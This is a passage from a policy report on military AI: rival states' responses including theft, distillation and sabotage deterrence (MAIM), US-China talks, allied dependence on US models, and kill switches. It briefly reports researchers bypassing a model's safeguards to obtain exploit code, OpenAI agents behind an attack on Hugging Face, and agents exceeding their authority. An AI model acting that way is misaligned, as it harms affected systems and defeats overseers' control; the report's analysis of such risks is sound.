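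His security argument is probably the strongest, since the laboratories' defences still seem too weak to stop a determined state. But the government could set security standards, vet staff and help guard data centres without owning anything. A single project would also hold more in one place, so one successful spy could take more.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson doubted that merging the laboratories would clearly improve security or calm the race with China. They worried most about the power it would concentrate, which the section on abuse of power discusses. A merger would also remove the rival models that a military can use to check one another. Those checks are imperfect, but in the small-model experiments described earlier, switching to models from different developers removed a bit over a third of the errors that two copies of one model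 would both miss.

US officials have taken some steps towards a national effort to develop AI. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people, and recommended giving the programme priority for supplies under the Defense Production Act. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to connect government supercomputers and scientific data for AI research. Neither step gives the state control of a frontier laboratory, and as of late November 2026 the government seems not to have announced a plan to take one over.

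The dispute with Anthropic is a weak argument for public ownership, because the Pentagon got the terms it wanted from other companies for far less than $2 trillion. The case would be stronger if one laboratory pulled well ahead of the rest and the government had nobody else to buy from, though by then the laboratory would presumably cost even more.

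## How rival states react

Private ownership of the model does little to reassure a rival government. The American military may end up with an AI laboratory's best work whether the US government buys the laboratory or is only a customer, and rival states have to plan for that possibility.

### Why a private owner doesn't reassure a rival

The same model weights can be used to answer a bank's customers and to sort intercepted phone calls. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share one underlying model, and a satellite photograph of a data centre running them would show the same roof, cooling units and power lines whichever was running. A rival state couldn't learn what the model was being used for by asking Anthropic, even if the company answered honestly, because Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude Gov.

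A rival also can't rely much on a supplier's published limits. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese academic account from Fudan University of the American military's use of commercial AI, describes the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies as a way to dilute any one company's power to enforce its own rules. It cites a report on Google's classified contract, which says that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but gives Google no veto over lawful government operations. Most of this material comes from the American government and Western news agencies, so it is not independent evidence of what the Pentagon does. But it shows that a Chinese reader can conclude from public sources alone that the companies' principles may not bind anybody inside a classified network.

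Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic's cooperation was evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic refused, but its competitors took over the work, and a foreign military planner has no reason to care which company's model helps find his missile launchers. The Fudan account also cites Cameron Stanley's figure that American forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

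### Stealing, copying and catching up

The response that takes the fewest resources is to steal the other side's technology. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the systems that connect them. The case did not involve a model's weights (the section on theft covers how well laboratories protect those). Spies can also approach the people who control the supply of chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Jensen Huang stepped down as head of the chipmaker Nvidia after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, whom the American government is investigating over possible chip smuggling. Those suspicions are unproven.

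A rival can also copy a model without breaking in, through a method called distillation. It opens accounts, sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter chip controls, so it had reasons to publicise the number. Distillation yields only an approximation, because the copy learns from a sample of the original model's answers. If the public model refuses to write code that exploits a software flaw, the sample will contain few examples of that skill.

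Building an equivalent system takes longest but leaves a state dependent on nobody. China's main difficulty is chips. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, defending his government's chip controls, said the Chinese were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said they had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy under licence because they want to develop their own. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep racing.

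### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

A state that doubts it can catch up may try to sabotage the leader's project instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, build a theory of deterrence on this. Their concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A state that built it could dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger every state. They argue that rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and that no state, knowing this, would dare to make an open bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

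Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of attacks that rival states could make on an AI project. The first is espionage, which at most companies would take only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the office-messaging program Slack. The second is covert sabotage, in which a bribed or blackmailed insider corrupts the training data, or hackers make chips fail more often. Training runs also fail by accident, so the victim may mistake sabotage for bad luck. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missiles, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

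We can write the attacker's calculation as a condition. Attacking pays if

q·L > C,

where q is the chance that the sabotage works, L the loss the attacker expects if the project succeeds, and C the expected cost of retaliation.

Much depends on L, which depends on what a government believes about future AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then develops weapons that can disarm everyone else at little risk to itself. For a government that believes this, L is close to the loss of the country. The second camp expects people to lose control of the AI, which makes L enormous for the builder as well. The third expects AI to replace a lot of human work without overturning the balance of power, which makes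 L more like the cost of falling behind in an important industry.

Suppose L is 100 on some scale, q is 0.4 and C is 30. The expected gain is 40, which is more than C, so the attack is worthwhile. But the formula assumes that the project would succeed if left alone. If the attacker is only 60% sure of that, it has to multiply the gain by 0.6, which gives 24, and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

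| Situation | Expected gain | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack on one large site | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 30 | Yes |
| Same, but the attacker is only 60% sure that the project would succeed | 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 = 24 | 30 | No |
| Certain success if left alone, but spread over many sites, which halves q | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 30 | No |
| Both problems, but a covert attack that is hard to trace | 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 12 | 10 | Yes |

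The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. As doubt about the target grows, an open attack quickly stops being justified, but quiet sabotage can still be worth trying because C is so low.

An attack can be worth making even if the threat of it doesn't deter the builder. If sabotage has a 40% chance of working (q = 0.4), the builder still has a 60% chance of success. If the builder values success at 100 and a wrecked project at −50, its expected result is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, so it carries on. It does better by stopping only when q exceeds two thirds. Three independent attempts at 0.4 each would have a combined 78% chance of working, which would be enough to deter the builder, but the attacker risks retaliation each time. MAIM therefore deters only if sabotage is likely to work, as well as worthwhile for the attacker.

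### What critics dispute

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes the assumption that states can see what their rivals are doing. Satellite images show cooling towers but not improvements in training methods, which might let a modest data centre produce a frontier model. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues, who had partly anticipated this problem, suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by an AI that reads a project's code on site and reports only whether the project breaks the rules. They call this idea speculative, and both sides would first have to trust the inspecting AI.

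Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), also doubt that states would know when to act. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI improves gradually, and each new model looks only a little more alarming than the last. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. The original paper does contain a possible threshold, the point at which AI research runs without human involvement. That point would be hard to recognise from outside, because a laboratory where AI does 90% of the research probably looks much like one where it does everything.

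Dispersed computing lowers q. A developer can train across several sites and store copies of unfinished weights elsewhere, so a saboteur who destroys one data hall may set the project back only weeks. Even a more destructive attack may only delay it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers it implausible that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently, though it might slow the most advanced projects for a while. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model for covert sabotage, fits this view fairly well. It wrecked perhaps a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

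The same critique warns of military escalation. Its best argument is that if laboratories became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that nobody can harden a project that well. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building one above ground and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders could still betray the project. They want states to agree not to try, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences to keep both sides vulnerable.

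Supporters of deterrence by sabotage also want laboratories to keep weights away from terrorists and small hostile states. On RAND's scale, this means security good enough to stop criminal gangs (SL3) but not the best foreign spies (SL5). A government that pays for SL5 to protect its weights would also block its rival's milder options for sabotage. SL5 could still be the right choice, because weak security helps thieves every day and deterrence by sabotage may never work. But anyone who supports both SL5 and deterrence by sabotage has to explain how they are compatible.

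*Against racing to AGI* doesn't reject deterrence altogether. It points out that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down rather than speed them up as a race does, and considers it most worth pursuing if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a bid for dominance was close. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run, though a good covert attack would leave little evidence.

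### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The usual legal test for whether an object is a lawful target comes from Article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An object qualifies, whoever owns it, if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. China is a party to the protocol and the United States and Iran are not, but most lawyers treat the core of the test as binding on everyone.

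A commercial data centre that runs a targeting platform during a war would meet the first half of this test. Whether it meets the second half is less certain, because destroying the building may gain the attacker very little if the platform switches to another site within minutes. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians, which is hard to estimate when the same building stores a hospital's records and processes a bank's payments. The case for attacking a data centre that is only training a commercial model is much weaker, because the model's military use may be years away or never come.

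These rules apply once an armed conflict exists. In peacetime, the UN Charter forbids a missile attack on another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it feared would help Iraq make a bomb, and the Council unanimously condemned the attack. A state that attacked to prevent a future superintelligence would be citing an even more distant threat.

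In early March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. Businesses that relied on Amazon's cloud in the region lost service. Iran's Fars news agency described the Bahrain attack as a way to find out what part such centres play in the enemy's military and intelligence work. If that was the purpose, the attack conflicted with the law, which requires an attacker to establish a target's military use before striking it.

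Nobody has publicly shown that these buildings ran Maven or Claude, and Amazon keeps its clouds for secret American work separate from its ordinary commercial ones. The strikes also provide little support for MAIM. Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it was already at war, so hitting one more target added little to the retaliation it faced. The strikes do show that a belligerent may hit a commercial cloud without proving much about what runs on it.

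### How China joins companies to the state

Americans distrust Chinese laboratories for much the same reasons, and Chinese law gives them further grounds. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their software to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, whereas American companies can largely choose whom to tell first.

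China also encourages private firms to work for the armed forces under "military–civil fusion", a national strategy since 2015. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related Chinese military contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Almost three quarters of the suppliers that won at least two were companies or institutes outside the traditional state-owned defence industry. So China relies on outside suppliers too, though it may depend less on any one of them. Several of China's best models have downloadable weights, so the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can run them on its own machines without asking the company. Chinese companies may not all hand over everything, despite their broad legal duty to cooperate, but no Chinese laboratory is known to have publicly refused the military as Anthropic did.

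The PLA wants AI for some of the same reasons as the Pentagon. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the PLA has sought to make decisions faster so that it can act before its adversaries. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Liao worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make.

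In public, Chinese officials criticise American military AI and call for international rules. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to a future like the one in *The Terminator*. The Fudan account is much more measured. It does not blame AI for the strike on the school in Minab, because the public evidence is insufficient. It proposes rules that neither the companies nor the military could change at will, with review before use and records that investigators can check afterwards. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, wants the United Nations to have a central role. China would have more allies there than in bilateral talks with the United States, but it also has a real interest in restraining a military that currently has better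 models.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was useful because the two countries had not said so jointly before, but the statement is not a treaty and has no means of inspection. It would also still allow an AI model to detect a supposed attack, interpret it and recommend a response, as long as a person makes the final decision.

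The United States and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026, as part of wider trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

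The US and Chinese governments gave different accounts even of the terminology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Agreeing on what counts as an incident will be harder. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental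 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Chinese proposals address many of the same issues. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster, lists possible topics for the November talks. The two sides would define major risks and serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report one. It also proposes giving more countries a voice. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

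Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" and that a human should always take part in the decision. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control and mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. If approving the operation were enough, a single approval could have covered all 13,000 targets in Iran.

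UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

### Whether anyone could check

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American headquarters and watch an officer press "approve" before each strike. After they leave, an administrator changes one setting so that the software approves a strike unless somebody objects within ten seconds. No satellite could detect the change, because the building, the computers and the model stay the same. American inspectors in China would have the same problem.

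Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear arms control as their template for AI but list three differences that make AI harder to control. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Warheads are physical objects that need large facilities, whereas software is easy to copy. AI also changes so quickly that a treaty could be out of date before negotiators finish it. Nuclear arms control has itself weakened. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

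Large training runs would be easier to monitor than military software because, for now, they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a site isn't training a new frontier model. But a limit on training wouldn't restrict how an army uses the models it already has, including whether humans control its strikes.

Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for arms control and suggest confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce fear through openness rather than limits. The incident channel is one such measure. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A channel would at least let them say so, but someone would first have to find out what had happened, and OpenAI needed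 about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

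## How allies and other states react

Most states have no frontier AI laboratory and take no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. A country such as Denmark or Japan has to get the best models from a foreign company, which can change its terms or withdraw. That company has to obey its own government, so the customer also depends on a foreign government with which it has no contract.

Hiring a second supplier from the same country does not protect a customer if that country's government orders its companies to cut off service. Suppose that each year a given company has a 5% chance of cutting off the customer by its own choice, the government has a 5% chance of ordering every company to do so, and all these events are independent. With one supplier, the customer has a nearly 10% chance of losing service (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). With two, the chance that both companies choose to leave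 is only 0.25%, but the chance of losing all service is still about 5.2%. Adding more suppliers from that country cannot bring it below 5%.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. A state that wants a non-American supplier therefore has little choice besides China, which most American allies would trust even less with military secrets.

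### The International Criminal Court's email

In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection.

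Both accounts can be true, since Khan could lose his account while the court kept its service. Microsoft's wording leaves open whether the company disconnected him or the court's own staff did so after talking to Microsoft. The answer matters a good deal for judging Microsoft but less to another customer, because either way an official in an allied country lost his email as a result of an American sanctions order, whatever the supplier wanted. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

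### The American directive of June 2026

The June 2026 order to Anthropic affected far more people. The American government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* (2026) appeared, so the best evidence comes from Anthropic and from lawyers who have described the order's legal grounds.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few selected partners on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a licence requirement, which has the same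 effect on a company without a licence. The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries such as Canada.

The directive caused the worldwide suspension, although it did not order one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, and outsiders have little to check its version against because, by its account, the government's letter gave no details of the concern.

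On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Reuters (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) put their number at more than 100 companies and institutions. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier. Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing access for its partners abroad.

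The harm to allied militaries was probably small, since nobody can have built much on a model that was three days old, but the precedent is more serious. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export, and that one of the two legal grounds for the order concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground had previously supported a licence requirement for every foreigner. A customer with staff in Canada has sued. Even if it wins, the department could gain the power to regulate remote access from a bill Congress is considering, and Washington may not need a formal order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was asked that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

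### How allies responded

Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met in France within days. Newsday (2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, was glad the Americans recognized that such models could be dangerous but called their response "strictly nationalist". He asked Trump not to keep the technology to himself, warned that American companies could lose value if they suddenly cut off access, and promised more money for French AI. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he also discussed with AI executives how allies might get the models through trusted partners.

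The European Commission accepted that the risks could justify restrictions but objected to an order that treated Europe the same as everyone else. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) notes that the order arrived while Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. The order was also in tension with Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, which aims to have allies build on American technology.

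After the suspension ended, access to the best hacking models still depended on the US government. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European frustration over this before the July summit. Britain had been among the few countries with early access to Mythos for testing, but that autumn the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British AI Security Institute new models until American officials had judged them secure. The administration reversed the policy in October after British lobbying. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

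### The choices open to a dependent state

The costs below come mostly from Woodward and Rogoyski, who call them rough orders of magnitude.

| Choice | Cost | Capability gap | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept dependence | Ordinary fees | None while access lasts | Company or government can end access at once |
| Negotiate guaranteed access | Fees plus political concessions | None, or a short delay | The other government can break its promise |
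| Host a licensed copy at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for computing, plus the licence | Grows until the next version arrives | New versions, chips and permission to export the weights |
| Use open-weight models | Similar computing costs, plus a few million dollars to adapt each model | Months in general ability, more in hacking | Hidden faults, and developers may stop publishing |
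| Build a frontier model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres | Probably large for years | Imported chips and scarce researchers |
| Pool resources | As above, shared | Perhaps smaller than alone | Imported chips, and partners who disagree |

Negotiating access can require major concessions even when a state pays little money. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get American chips and a partnership on a huge data-centre campus. A smaller state might offer a military base or votes at the United Nations, and might have to offer something else when the agreement is next renewed.

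A country is better protected against a sudden cut-off if it keeps a copy of the model's weights at home and has local staff who can run the model. But the United States can block the export of the weights. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration cancelled it that May, but the legal powers behind it remain. Suppliers may also hesitate to keep the weights, their most valuable file, in a foreign building that spies could enter.

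A state that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without anyone's permission. How much capability it gives up by relying on one depends on the task. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average on its general index. The British and American tests of China's Kimi K3 in July 2026 found a wider gap in hacking. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 flaws in a browser engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the previous best open model. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws (with their safeguards switched off, as in the network test described earlier). A military could therefore translate intercepts on an open model with little loss, but would be at a disadvantage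 defending its networks against an attacker with a better model.

A state can afford to run Kimi K3. Its developer recommends at least 64 AI chips working together. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3–5 billion, so 64 would cost roughly $2–3 million, though they couldn't serve a whole ministry. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights and owning the computers to run them, because a hosted service can close as easily as Anthropic's did. Reports in July said the United States might restrict access to Chinese open models, and China could also stop publishing them, so a state that waits for an emergency to download one could be too late.

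Building a competitive model looks out of reach for almost everyone. Isambard-AI, Britain's leading public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster needs 25 to 35 times as much. European companies disagree about whether to try. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Mistral-Chef* that Arthur Mensch, head of the French laboratory Mistral, considers it a basic mistake to leave frontier models to the United States and China. Max Junestrand, whose Swedish company Legora sells legal software built on other companies' models, thinks a competitive European laboratory is unrealistic. Both men have a commercial interest in their position, but the figures support Junestrand's for now, at least on training the very best models. Mistral is valued at €21 billion, less than 2% of Anthropic's value.

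Pooling resources would narrow that gap. At a meeting in Paris in early December 2026, Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to expand Europe's computing capacity for advanced models. Macron said the initiatives' budgets and timetables were still undecided, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026). HeadTopics' *Intelligence artificielle : L'Europe accélère sa souveraineté technologique* reports that the projects presented at the meeting total just over €3 billion and that seven states, including Germany, France and Poland, have begun to cooperate. That total is about the price of one cluster of 100,000 chips, and it also has to cover much else.

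Allies could also pool their efforts with the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that they train frontier models together in a public-private project. Allies would presumably get a say in who may use the models. They would also need copies of the weights on their own soil, or the United States could still cut off their access in a dispute.

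### NATO, Palantir and the search for alternatives

NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for its operational military headquarters, about six months after it set out what it needed. In June 2026 it declared the system ready for routine use across the alliance. NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters that he had found nothing else that could combine such varied data so flexibly.

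Members have made different choices. Poland bought Maven but insisted on keeping the servers and keys, as the first section described, and Britain gave Palantir a defence contract worth about £240 million at the end of 2025. CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* reports that Palantir is not on Germany's shortlist for a military data platform it wants to deploy from 2027. An unnamed source said the candidates wouldn't match Palantir but could do about 80% of what Germany needs within a year. That may be acceptable if the missing fifth is only a matter of convenience rather than, for example, the ability to find mobile launchers in time.

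The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European replacement within two years. France is developing its own platform, Arcadia, with several suppliers and hopes to have a version for use in the field by mid-2027, although its domestic intelligence service renewed its Palantir contract in December 2025. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure.

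Replacing Palantir would not by itself remove the dependence on American technology, because a German or French platform could still rely on an American language model. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, argues that European allies need their own advanced models to coordinate military operations without the United States. Arcadia and Mistral together could give France its own version of both the platform and the language model. There seems to be no public test of whether Mistral's models are good enough for wartime planning.

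### Whether dependence binds allies or exposes them

Armies that fight together benefit from sharing a system. If a Polish radar operator and a German artillery officer use the same map, they don't have to email each other coordinates. Six European platforms could slow NATO down even if each one worked. Germany's army chief, Christian Freuding, has named compatibility between platforms as one of the main problems for alliances.

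Sharing also gives the supplier's country a reason to protect its customers. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argues for a common set of Western AI tools and thinks Australia and Britain should have had priority access to Mythos, because American intelligence also relies on its allies (HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*). The same article says Anthropic is considering a training site in Australia. The site would give the Australian government some influence, though American export law could still apply to the model.

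The opposing case draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the hub of a network can cut others off from it or watch what passes through it. Woodward and Rogoyski apply this argument to AI. The United States has done both to friendly states. In March 2025 it paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week and blocked its access to some commercial satellite images while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including NATO members. The two agencies read those countries' messages for decades.

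Neither case involved a language model, and no public evidence shows that Washington has used Maven or Claude to spy on an ally. But the CLOUD Act of 2018 provides part of the legal means, because it lets American authorities compel companies to hand over data they control, even from a data centre abroad. Poland insists on holding the encryption keys, which protects its stored data against such a demand. This protects less well against a dishonest supplier, because the software has to decrypt a report before analysing it. Poland therefore also has to watch what the software sends out.

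For most wars that NATO plans for, the risk that the United States could disable its allies' maps seems worth taking, because it would be fighting on the same side and would have little reason to do so. The danger comes when an ally wants to act alone or against American wishes. Denmark, whose territory of Greenland Trump has repeatedly said he wants, would be unwise to rely only on an American company's software to plan the island's defence. A modest national system with an open model would cover that case, if staff practised on it often enough to trust it.

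Allies have some leverage in return. American laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and the factories that make their chips need machines from the Dutch company ASML. This gives Europe a reason to expect fair treatment in ordinary years, but the leverage would take effect slowly in a crisis. Chips already in data centres would keep working for years after ASML stopped deliveries, whereas European customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours.

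## Safeguards in contracts and technical design

European customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could only wait for the US government to reverse its decision. A military can prepare for such a loss by testing a second supplier's model, keeping its own copy, and owning the rules and records around it. These measures do little to stop the military from misusing a model. Contract limits, outside records and the model's refusals address that danger, with mixed success.

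### A second supplier and a rehearsed switch

A second supplier protects a military if the first one leaves, fails or falls behind. The Pentagon took this approach after its break with Anthropic, but the eight companies it signed up for classified work don't offer eight interchangeable models. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing on which models run, and the start-up Reflection AI had not yet released a model. If two models run in the same cloud, a failure of that cloud will stop both.

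A replacement model needs technical preparation as well as a signed contract. If a headquarters has 40 tools built on one model, and five engineers each need two days to adjust and test a tool for another model, the change takes 16 working days. The engineers could do this work in advance, and the staff could then run everything on the second model for one day a month to learn what it does badly. The engineers would have to test all 40 tools again whenever either model changed, which roughly doubles the work, and in a quiet year cutting the spare model would look like an easy way to save money.

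As earlier sections explained, having a second supplier only partly guards against errors, and it does not protect against a government that orders both companies to stop or an official who sets the rules for both.

### A copy the government can freeze and restore

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that the government needs the contractual and technical power to stop a critical AI system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and keep working if its relationship with the supplier fails. Claude Gov already met part of this standard because Anthropic couldn't alter or switch off the copy in use.

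The military needs more than the old weights to go back to an earlier version of a model. If staff have rewritten the instructions in 40 tools to suit the new model, the old one may perform badly with them. The military therefore has to save each version's weights, instructions, tool settings and test results together.

The power to stop the system is for emergencies such as an agent exceeding its authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed a requirement for "effective shutdown controls" in an October letter to California's governor. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, has called technical kill switches redundant, according to the same article. Who controls the shutdown matters a great deal to a military, because a supplier with that power could also use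 it to stop an agent that is working usefully.

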